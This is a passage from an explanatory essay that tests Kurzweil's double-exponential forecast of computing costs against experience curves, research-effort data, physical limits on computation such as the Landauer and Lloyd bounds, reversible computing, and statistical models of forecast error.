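Yet the price-performance of AI chips rose 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, partly because silicon is now a tiny part of what buyers pay for. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest printable size. At $20,000 a wafer, two such dies cost about $670 before losses to defects, while analysts put the price of an Nvidia Rubin chip, which has two of them, at $55,000. The rest covers packaging, testing, research and profit. Most of the recent gains in performance must have come from design, such as devoting more of the chip to matrix multiplication.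 Such gains are limited because the share of a chip's area devoted to one task cannot exceed 100 per cent, just as there was a limit to the gains from the shorter steps that made processors faster in the 1990s.

### Costs that fall with cumulative production

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936 that aircraft became cheaper to build by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Researchers have since found similar patterns in many industries, and they call the relation an experience curve or Wright's law. If X is the number of units made so far,

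cost = a · X^(−b).

Unit cost typically falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, so the 200th aircraft costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th. This means 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The formula does not include the date, so a forecast for a given year also requires an assumption about how fast production grows.

In 1979 the economist Devendra Sahal showed what happens when it grows exponentially. If X = X₀ · e^(rt), then

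cost = a · X₀^(−b) · e^(−brt),

which is an exponential fall at the rate b · r. Suppose cumulative production grows by 60 per cent a year. Each year then multiplies cost by 1.6^(−0.32) = 0.86, a fall of 14 per cent. Wright's law thus turns into a version of Moore's law, and for a double exponential, production itself would have to grow double-exponentially. At 20 per cent per doubling, the rate that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2025 would require cumulative production to grow about elevenfold in a single year.

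Kurzweil's equations contain an experience curve. In the version with a growing budget, knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to N · V, the computing power sold each year, so W is proportional to all the computing power ever sold. Price-performance V is proportional to W, so cost is proportional to 1/W. This is Wright's law with b = 1, where every doubling of cumulative production halves the cost. With b at its usual value of 0.32, his growing budget would produce a plain exponential, because b has the same role here as φ.

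Recent AI chips fit the usual value surprisingly well. Their total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while price-performance has grown 49 per cent a year, so b is roughly

ln 1.49 / ln 3.3 = 0.33,

or a 21 per cent fall in cost per doubling. I would not lean on this figure, a cautious forecaster might say, and with reason: the calculation is partly circular, because when computing gets cheaper the same budget buys more of it.

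The same difficulty affects experience curves in general. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, list several reasons why costs might fall as production grows even if workers learn nothing from production. Larger factories have lower unit costs. Companies that expect high sales spend more on research. Lower prices also attract more buyers, so falling costs may cause production to grow rather than the reverse. As long as production grows smoothly, Wright's law and a simple trend in time predict the same costs, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

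If every chip factory shut down for five years, costs would resume from where they stopped under an experience curve, but would drop straight to the old path under a trend in time. Something like the opposite happened during the Second World War, when production of military equipment rose abruptly. A later study by Lafond's group, which Singh and colleagues cite, found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. So production probably does help cause costs to fall, but a forecaster who credits it with the whole trend will overstate how far extra production can lower them.

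Kurzweil's measure uses prices, which may not follow costs, and chip prices have lately risen along with output. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the 15% increase is expected in the second half of 2026, even though TSMC had expanded its 3 nm production to at least 160,000 wafers a month. *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (TechNews, 2026) attributes the increases planned for 2027 to materials, equipment and new factories abroad. These increases also apply to older processes, with which TSMC has many years of experience. TSMC's finance chief similarly cited inflation, according to *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026).

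Prices depend on more than production costs. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, points out that demand for AI chips has given manufacturers more power to set prices. A shortage of this kind doesn't refute Wright's law, which concerns the cost of production, but a forecast of prices must also assume that profit margins stay about the same.

### Where the exponent might come from

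Wright's law would be more trustworthy if someone could explain the value of b without fitting it to the data. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues derive b from how a product's parts depend on one another.

In their model, a product has many components, each with its own cost. Changing one component forces changes in others, so every change affects a cluster of d components. An engineer picks a component at random and draws random new costs for its whole cluster. The engineer keeps the change only if the new total is lower.

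If each attempt to improve a single component draws a new cost at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the new cost is lower equals the present cost, c. A successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected change per attempt is −c · c/2. Each success makes the next one less likely, so progress slows, and the cost falls roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of attempts.

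Clusters make it slower still. If three components have to be cheap together and their costs have already halved, a random draw is only an eighth as likely to improve on them. It then takes about eight times as many attempts to halve the cost again. In general,

b = 1/(γ · d),

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. When γ · d is 3, each doubling of the number of attempts lowers the cost by about 20 per cent, which is the value that many studies report. The b = 1 implied by Kurzweil's equations requires γ · d to be 1, as with components that never affect one another. A modern chip, in which billions of transistors share wires, power and heat, seems a poor candidate.

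When some components depend on more parts than others, the cluster that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the total cost. The cost then stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly. This explains uneven growth more specifically than Modis's appeal to S-curves, because an engineer could in principle identify the bottleneck before the pause begins.

McNerney and colleagues' derivation assumes that engineers search blindly, but real engineers know some physics and can improve on the present design instead of starting afresh. The model also keeps the pattern of dependencies fixed, although that pattern changed completely between relay machines and integrated circuits. The formula depends on the number of attempts, which researchers can only estimate from a proxy such as production. McNerney and colleagues propose testing the model by charting the dependencies in several technologies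 and checking whether more complicated designs improve more slowly, but this is difficult because γ is hard to measure separately. The model therefore offers a plausible mechanism for Wright's law but leaves the rate for computing unknown.

### More researchers for every doubling

Production is an indirect measure of the effort that goes into improving a technology. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure research effort instead. They find that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research budgets by the wages of highly skilled workers.

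From this figure one can estimate φ, the exponent on existing knowledge, which has to be exactly 1 for Kurzweil's double exponential. Let A be the density of chips and R the number of researchers. With a constant k,

growth rate of A = k · R · A^(φ−1).

The growth rate stayed roughly constant, so R must have grown in proportion to A^(1−φ). A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes 21.5 doublings, or a factor of about three million. Therefore

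18 = 3,000,000^(1−φ)

1 − φ = ln 18 / ln 3,000,000 = 0.19,

and φ is about 0.8. Since this is below 1, a research force that grows exponentially produces an ordinary exponential.

The estimate uses two totals and assumes that twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, φ is higher. For example, φ is 0.9 if output grows only with the square root of their number. But φ stays below 1 as long as additional researchers contribute anything, so the conclusion does not depend much on the assumption.

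A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to an earlier version of the study, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. The commentator argued that the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the one in the early 1970s, so needing 25 times as many researchers hardly seems surprising, and that nobody should have taken exponential growth as the natural standard. This is a fair objection to the word "harder" in the study's title, but it doesn't affect the forecast, because a 25-fold increase over 25 doublings gives almost the same φ.

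The equation also shows how much the trend depended on hiring more researchers, whose number grew about seven per cent a year. If that growth had stopped at the end of the period, density would have kept rising, but its doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four within 15 years and to six within 30. For Kurzweil's formula to hold from 2005 to 2045, research effort would have to increase about 740-fold, assuming that price-performance has the same φ as density. A steady doubling every two years over those 40 years would require a 15-fold increase.

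Some evidence suggests that effort is not the cause. Singh and colleagues cite a finding that technologies improved exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, and conclude that the trend is independent of effort. However, patents are only a rough measure of research, because companies differ greatly in how readily they apply for them. If Singh and colleagues are right, a forecaster has no mechanism to rely on and can only extrapolate the trend over time.

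### Targets that companies share

Bloom and colleagues' figures do not explain why transistor density grew so steadily while the research behind it became much more expensive. One explanation is that companies aimed for a fixed pace and hired as many people as they needed to maintain it.

Chipmakers and their suppliers had good reason to coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software, and each comes from a different supplier that has to start work years ahead. Suppliers have no customers yet if they finish early, and they hold up everyone else if they finish late. In the early 1990s the American industry began to publish a roadmap that listed what each part of the supply chain had to achieve by which year. Companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the roadmap became the International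 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Customers also planned around the expected improvements. A phone maker that expects a faster chip in two years designs a product that needs one, and will buy from a rival chipmaker if the chip doesn't arrive. Gordon Moore described the trend as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A target of this sort sets a fixed improvement at fixed intervals, which makes the growth exponential. To produce a double exponential, chip makers would have had to keep shortening the interval. They did shorten it in the late 1990s, from three years per generation to two, and progress was faster for a few years. But in 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's interval had lengthened to about two and a half years.

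The international roadmap ended in 2016. Its final edition projected that transistors would stop shrinking around 2021, after which manufacturers would have to build upwards. By 2016 only a handful of companies could still afford the newest processes, down from more than twenty around 2002, and phones and data centres needed different kinds of chips. The industry would have had no reason to abandon the target if shared belief had been enough to sustain the pace, but agreeing on a date could not eliminate leakage or make factories cheap.

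Density kept rising after 2016, however, so the roadmap was not indispensable either. The engineering society IEEE started a broader successor, and in practice TSMC and a few large customers now set the timetable. Nvidia has announced that it will release a new generation of AI chips every year, which still coordinates its suppliers. But this coordination now depends on very few companies and on customers continuing to spend heavily on AI. Coordination explains the regularity of progress better than its speed, which depends on what engineers can build.

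### AI as a chip designer

In all of these relations, people do the research. If AI systems take over part of it, the effort behind each doubling could grow with computing power, and this might change the value of φ.

According to TechSpot, the industry expects AI-assisted design to reduce the rise in costs. Savings in design alone would lower the price of computing only slightly. IBS estimates reported by Live in the Future put the cost of designing a chip at $51 million for 28 nm, $542 million for 5 nm and up to $1.5 billion for a complex graphics processor at 3 nm. If AI halved the highest figure and a million of the chips were sold, the saving would be $750 per chip, less than two per cent of the price of a Rubin.

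Better designs could matter more than cheaper ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming version of its AI chip. In McNerney and colleagues' model, with b at one third, ten times as many such attempts in total lower the cost by a factor of 2.2. An AI system that understands the design could do better, because the model assumes blind search.

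Feedback would have the larger effect. If the effective amount of research grows with computing power as A^s, because more computing means more AI researchers, the exponent on A becomes φ + s. With φ at 0.8, the exponent reaches 1 when s is about 0.2, which means every doubling of A adds 14 per cent to research effort. At that value of s, the equation gives Kurzweil's double exponential if people's research budgets also keep growing. If s is higher, the equation gives infinite price-performance at a finite date, unless delays or physical limits intervene. If s is lower, growth remains exponential, though faster than without AI.

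Fourteen per cent is a low threshold, so a forecaster can't dismiss this possibility. But the calculation assumes that AI can replace every kind of research on chips. Much of that research is building and testing things, and even a perfect design takes time to manufacture. If AI speeds up design but not experiments, the experiments become the bottleneck and each additional AI researcher adds less than the last.

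A rise in φ should eventually reduce the research needed for each doubling, but the industry's costs do not yet show such a reduction. Through 2026, new factories have become more expensive with each generation, and transistors have hardly become cheaper. These figures may lag behind any rise in φ, because engineers began designing the chips now on sale several years ago, when AI systems could do much less of the work.

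## Physical limits and the time each curve leaves

The laws of physics strictly limit what a given amount of energy can compute, but they don't guarantee any growth towards those limits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates the highest of these limits but sees no particular reason for Moore's law to continue, calling it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

### The heat from erasing a bit

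The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information gives off heat of at least

kT · ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that draws one kilowatt can erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second.

Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. But the laws of motion never merge two different states of an isolated system, so the difference must survive somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it passes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. An AND gate also loses information, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. A NOT gate loses none, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

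The figure assumes that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the machine can't work out its value from other stored data. It also depends on temperature, and at −269°C it is 72 times lower. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that runs there at an estimated five times the limit. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even a perfect one uses enough energy to bring the total back to kT · ln 2 at room temperature, and real ones use much more.

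### The fastest possible kilogram

A different limit depends on the energy that a machine contains, whether or not any of it turns into heat. According to a theorem of quantum mechanics by Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least

πħ / (2E)

seconds to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one (ħ is Planck's reduced constant). For simple operations such as flipping a bit, this allows 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. A computation that runs through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, so Margolus and Levitin give 3 × 10³³.

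Lloyd applied the bit-flipping rate to one kilogram of matter, which contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². That much energy allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total rate unchanged.

To reach this figure, a computer would have to use all of its mass as energy for computing, under complete control. Lloyd compares the inside of such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations, or the heat from correcting them would destroy it. Even at that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

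Lloyd's figure for the number of operations is less secure than the theorem behind it, because the step from one to the other is open to dispute. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) cites an objection by Jordan that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run. A realistic bound also needs assumptions about how densely the machine stores information and how quickly it moves that information.

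### What present transistors could achieve

Chips that use today's type of transistor will stop becoming more energy-efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that such chips could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Each operation would still use as much energy as erasing 74,000 bits at Landauer's limit.

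Part of the gap comes from reliability. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and heat can carry the bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). That probability is one half at Landauer's minimum, about one in a thousand at ten times the minimum, and about one in 10³⁰ at a hundred times. An error rate of one in a thousand is far too high for a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, and so more than 10²⁰ opportunities for an error every second. Ho and colleagues therefore allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or about ten to 350 times Landauer's minimum.

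One operation also takes many switches. A circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at a time. A real chip needs more transistors to direct the work, so the estimate ranges from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

The wires between the transistors use about as much energy again. Charging them costs

C · L · N · V²,

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but on and off then differ so little that correcting the errors would probably cancel the saving. Ho and colleagues assume between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

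With the middle value of every range, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published estimate is lower because Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges, and in many draws one of the two energies was far above its middle value and made up most of the total. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction.

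They calculate that 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, released in 2022. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as it has recently for AI chips, chips would reach that level around 2038. Chip processes alone are improving more slowly. According to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026), IBM's newest experimental process is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021 and could reach the market within five years. A 207-fold gain would take about ten improvements of that size.

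Kurzweil measures computers by their purchase price, which leaves out electricity, but a limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit how far the cost of computing can fall. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years cost another $3,000 in electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free and reached the estimated efficiency limit, the full cost of a calculation would fall about 2,200-fold, and after that it could fall only if electricity got cheaper. In Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar grows by that factor in less than ten years.

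This limit applies to one technology, so it would not surprise Kurzweil, who expects another to take over. The estimate excludes alternatives such as optical computing, analog computing, and designs that calculate inside the memory. Landauer's limit would still apply to any of these that erase information.

### When each curve arrives

Turning these limits into dates requires assumptions about how much power a $1,000 machine draws and how many bits it erases per calculation. The first three rows of the table are for a machine that draws one kilowatt, and the last two are for a machine with a mass of one kilogram. The table compares Kurzweil's formula with an exponential that starts at 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit calculations per second for $1,000, the average for AI chips sold at the end of 2025, and doubles every 1.7 years. The practical limit is also for eight-bit numbers and uses Ho and colleagues'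 assumption that doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the energy. For Lloyd's limits, one calculation counts as one operation.

| Limit | Calculations per second | Kurzweil's formula | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present transistors, practical limit | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2029 | 2048 |
| Landauer, 1,000 erasures per calculation | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 2036 | 2062 |
| Landauer, one erasure per calculation | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2043 | 2078 |
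| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 2075 | 2171 |
| Lloyd, all mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2090 | 2232 |

One erasure per calculation is very optimistic for ordinary circuits, in which a single multiplication uses dozens of switches. One kilowatt is also generous. At the 2023 price, $1,000 bought a thirtieth of an H100, and that share draws 23 watts. At that ratio of power to price, the dates for one erasure would come earlier, in 2039 and 2069. Ten kilowatts would delay the formula's date only from 2043 to about 2045, because the formula is rising so fast by then.

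Kurzweil forecasts that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2049. If each calculation erased one bit, Landauer's limit would require the machine to draw at least 290 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost about $250,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The forecast therefore requires a computer that erases far less than one bit per calculation, at most about one per 290 calculations if it runs on one kilowatt.

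In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil wrote that the physics of computation leaves "trillions fold improvement yet to go", and that computing had already improved by trillions since it began. This is a good answer to someone who thinks computing is nearly finished, but a double exponential would use up a trillionfold gain quickly. Counting from 2012, his formula reaches that limit by about 2046, while an exponential with a doubling time of 1.7 years takes 68 years, until 2080. If ten trillionfold remains instead, the limit comes only two years later on his formula and nearly six years later on the exponential.

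A trillionfold gain on the formula's 2012 value is also 12 times what Landauer's limit allows a one-kilowatt machine that performs one erasure per calculation. Although Kurzweil denies that computing will come near the physical limit this century, his formula reaches even Lloyd's limit for an exploding kilogram of matter by 2090. The formula must fail before then, whatever technologies people invent, unless Jordan's objection turns out to raise the limit a great deal. The exponential must also fail, but more than a century later.

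### Computing without erasing

A computer can, in principle, avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that every computation can run in reversible steps, which let the machine recover its earlier state. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards until its memory is blank. That leaves nothing to erase, and Lloyd concludes from Landauer's principle that computation doesn't have to give off heat.

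Running backwards takes extra steps or extra memory. In a calculation with 128 stages, a machine with room to save all 128 results can finish and clear the intermediate ones in 255 moves. With room for only eight, it has to recompute results it has already cleared, and Bennett's method takes 3⁷ = 2,187 moves. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, note that 128 stages is also the most that a machine with room for eight results can complete without erasing. Room for each additional result doubles this maximum but nearly triples the number of moves.

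Those moves use energy too. A reversible move uses no energy only if it takes forever, so a machine with a deadline may use less energy overall by erasing some of its results. Thumann and Soloveichik work out when it should erase. If erasing a saved result takes less energy than one reversible move, the machine should erase every time. If erasing takes eight times as much energy as a move and there is room for four results, the best plan is to advance four stages in nine reversible moves and then erase once. This uses (9 + 8)/4 = 4.25 moves' worth of energy per stage, compared with nine for erasing at every stage.

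Engineers build such machines with adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower voltages gradually and return most of the charge to the power supply. The possible saving is much larger than Landauer's minimum, because ordinary transistors waste all their switching energy. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, the energy these circuits use per operation falls roughly in proportion to their speed. At half the speed, each operation uses half the energy and the chip draws a quarter of the power, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip at half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes this as the main attraction for AI, where many processors can share a job, and adds that cooler chips can be placed closer together.

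The same trade worsens price-performance. Cutting the energy per calculation tenfold means running each chip at a tenth of the speed, so a buyer needs ten times as many chips for the same output, and $1,000 buys a tenth as many calculations per second. Reversible circuits also need additional wiring and parts. The *Software Whitepaper* from Vaire, a London company that designs reversible chips, acknowledges that the approach uses more silicon. Reversible computing could therefore get Kurzweil's curve past Landauer's limit only if chips became cheap enough to make up for running slowly.

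The prototypes are still far from that limit. In August 2025, Vaire tested a chip called Ice River that used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, that saving equals about one year of progress. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy. One of the founders told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the chip's logic consisted of simple, unoptimised adders and shift registers. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of efficiency gains of up to 4,000-fold, and a plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

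Earlier attempts give reason to doubt that schedule. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) reports that about a dozen programmes have made adiabatic test chips and that many of the chips worked, but that none led to a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store the returned energy between clock cycles, because they lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors would lose less. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of them could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but that an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

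## Forecasting computing without a law

Present types of transistor may have one or two decades of improvement left, but neither physics nor any of the candidate laws determines how fast they will improve. A company that has to order computers for 2030 still needs a forecast. Life insurers are in the same position when they predict next year's deaths from a pattern that is not guaranteed to continue. They can do this because the errors of many earlier forecasts are on record. Nobody kept such a record for technology, so researchers have had to reconstruct one.

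### Forecasts from every past date

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, and for every past date they could use, they fitted a curve to the data up to that date and compared its forecasts with what happened later. This kind of out-of-sample test is called hindcasting.

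One study tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. In Wright's law, cost falls as cumulative production grows. In a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. A third formula used annual instead of cumulative production, so cost depended only on the industry's current size. The other three combined two of these or added a delay. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, but errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

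One formula, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fitted the early data well but then made such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its extra constant had let it fit noise in the early data. Kurzweil's curve also has one more constant than an exponential, but none of the six formulas was a double exponential, so this test doesn't show how his would have done.

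Wright's and Moore's laws forecast almost equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond and colleagues, who tested 51 products, show that the two laws have the same expected error when production grows this way, and that Wright's law does better when production grows unevenly. For Wright's law, their test also used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

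If the total computing power of AI chips only doubled each year from now on, instead of growing 3.3-fold, the experience curve that fits their recent record would give price-performance growth of 26 per cent a year. Price-performance would then rise tenfold in a decade, compared with 54-fold at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year.

### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and derived a formula for the size of the error. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

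y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes computers 20 per cent more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20 per cent. Someone who fits a straight line to y expects the cost to return to that line.

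Suppose that a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The variance of the error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate grows τ-fold over τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². When τ is larger than m, error in the estimated growth rate adds more to the forecast's variance than future shocks do.

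This formula requires the forecaster to know K. If the forecaster instead estimates K from the same m years, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), provided m is greater than 3. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, in which large misses are more common than in a normal distribution.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from five yearly changes. The errors grew with τ much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to point the same way, so they cancel less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share θ of each shock carry over into the following year, which changes the variance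 to

K² / (1 + θ²) · [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ].

With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. But estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25, so the higher value probably also makes up for other faults in the model, such as not accounting for changes in growth rates.

The sample is not ideal for computing, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. The selection also used hindsight, because it depended on each technology's whole record. Nuclear power was excluded because its costs had risen, but a forecaster in the early years couldn't have known to leave it out. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

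### A ten-year range for computing

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the yearly growth in price-performance implies a gain of between 22-fold and 159-fold over ten years. The interval covers only the uncertainty about how fast price-performance grew between 2023 and 2025 and leaves out any later shocks, so these figures do not give the full range for 2035.

Take 0.2 as an illustrative value of K, which means that price-performance typically departs from its trend by about 20 per cent in a year. With three years of data and independent shocks, the standard deviation of the ten-year error is

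0.2 · √(10 + 100/3) = 1.32.

A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. Since e^(1.96 × 1.32) is about 13, the gain would lie between 54/13 and 54 × 13, or about 4 and 710.

That value of K is probably too low. Farmer and Lafond report 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to improve less steadily. The line they fitted to all 53 technologies gives a K of 0.32 for one improving by 49 per cent a year.

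| Years of data | K | Shocks | 95% range for the gain from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | independent | 4 to 710 |
| 30 | 0.2 | independent | 13 to 226 |
| 30 | 0.2 | correlated | 8 to 370 |
| 30 | 0.32 | correlated | 2.5 to 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.32 | correlated | 0.3 to 9,700 |

Kurzweil's formula gives a gain of about 4,000-fold over the same decade, which is outside every range except the last. That range rests on only three years of data and is so wide that it includes computing being three times as expensive in 2035 as in 2025.

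The central figure also depends on how growth is measured. Epoch AI got 49 per cent a year by fitting a line through 12 quarters of data, but Farmer and Lafond's method uses only the first and last values. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold between those values, or about 40 per cent a year, which gives a 28-fold gain in ten years instead of 54-fold.

A longer record gives some support to the higher figure. Nordhaus's doubling time covers 1995 to 2006, the study of 470 graphics processors covers the years up to 2021, and Epoch AI's recent rate can stand in for the rest. Joined end to end, they give about 18 doublings in 30 years, or one every 1.6 years. Because the three series measure different things and the pace changed considerably, a sceptical forecaster might treat the rows with 30 years of data as the narrowest defensible ranges.

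### How often trends break

The random walk has a constant growth rate, μ. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber looked at several trends in computing and found that many had not kept a constant rate. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Processor clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project their growth to 2016. The cost of SRAM, a fast type of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

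Hard disk prices had fallen at a steady rate for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat, as they would after a permanent shock. A forecaster who expected them to fall back to their earlier trend would have been wrong.

Growth in DRAM chip capacity slowed twice. Capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Extending the old pace from 1998 to 2010 would have given a forecast of a 256-fold gain, eight times the actual 32-fold gain. That is a large error, but it would have fallen within a 95 per cent range, which extends to a factor of 26 either way with 20 years of data and the K that Farmer and Lafond found for DRAM prices.

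So the range does allow for ordinary changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model them, but some of their 53 technologies went through such changes, and the errors they matched include the effects. The range does not allow for kinds of change that none of those technologies experienced. For example, AI systems might take over most chip research, or a war might shut the factories in Taiwan that make nearly all the advanced chips. A forecaster can't estimate how likely either event is from a record of plastics, solar panels and DRAM.

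Knowing how often technologies depart from their past trends would help forecasters, but the available counts are of sudden jumps, not slowdowns. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate all at once. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. These counts don't show that a quarter of all trends jump, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*.

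A growth rate can also rise without a jump. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, finds that costs have fallen more with each doubling of experience since about 2010 than they did before. A forecast based on the earlier decades would have been too pessimistic.

### Whether a long record helps

Kurzweil often appeals to the length of his record. A general rule known as Lindy's law might support him. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) explains that, under this law, a technology's expected future life is proportional to its present age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived a similar rule from a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. If he had arrived at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 95 per cent chance that the moment fell in the middle 95 per cent. In that case, at least one-fortieth of the Wall's life was over and at least one-fortieth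 remained, so its future would be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

For a trend that began in 1900, this gives a remaining life of between 3 and 4,900 years. That range is too wide to show whether the trend will last until 2049.

The physicist Carlton Caves objects to Gott's rule itself. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that assuming a random visit doesn't justify a prediction about a particular thing whose age we know. The rule gives anything a one-in-three chance that its remaining life will be at least twice its current age, so a woman of 60 would have a one-in-three chance of reaching 180. We reject this because we know how long people live. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, an earlier and fuller version of the critique, quotes Gott's use of the rule to predict that the human species will last at least another 5,100 years.

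The philosopher Toby Ord, cited in the paper on Lindy's law, thinks the Lindy effect can be a useful guide when we know little about lifespans. We know more about computing, including when and why several of its component trends ended.

Computing has been getting cheaper for at least 80 years, which is some reason to expect further improvement. That history doesn't support a forecast of acceleration, because the doubling time has not kept shrinking for nearly as long. In Nordhaus's data, it lengthened for three decades after 1945.

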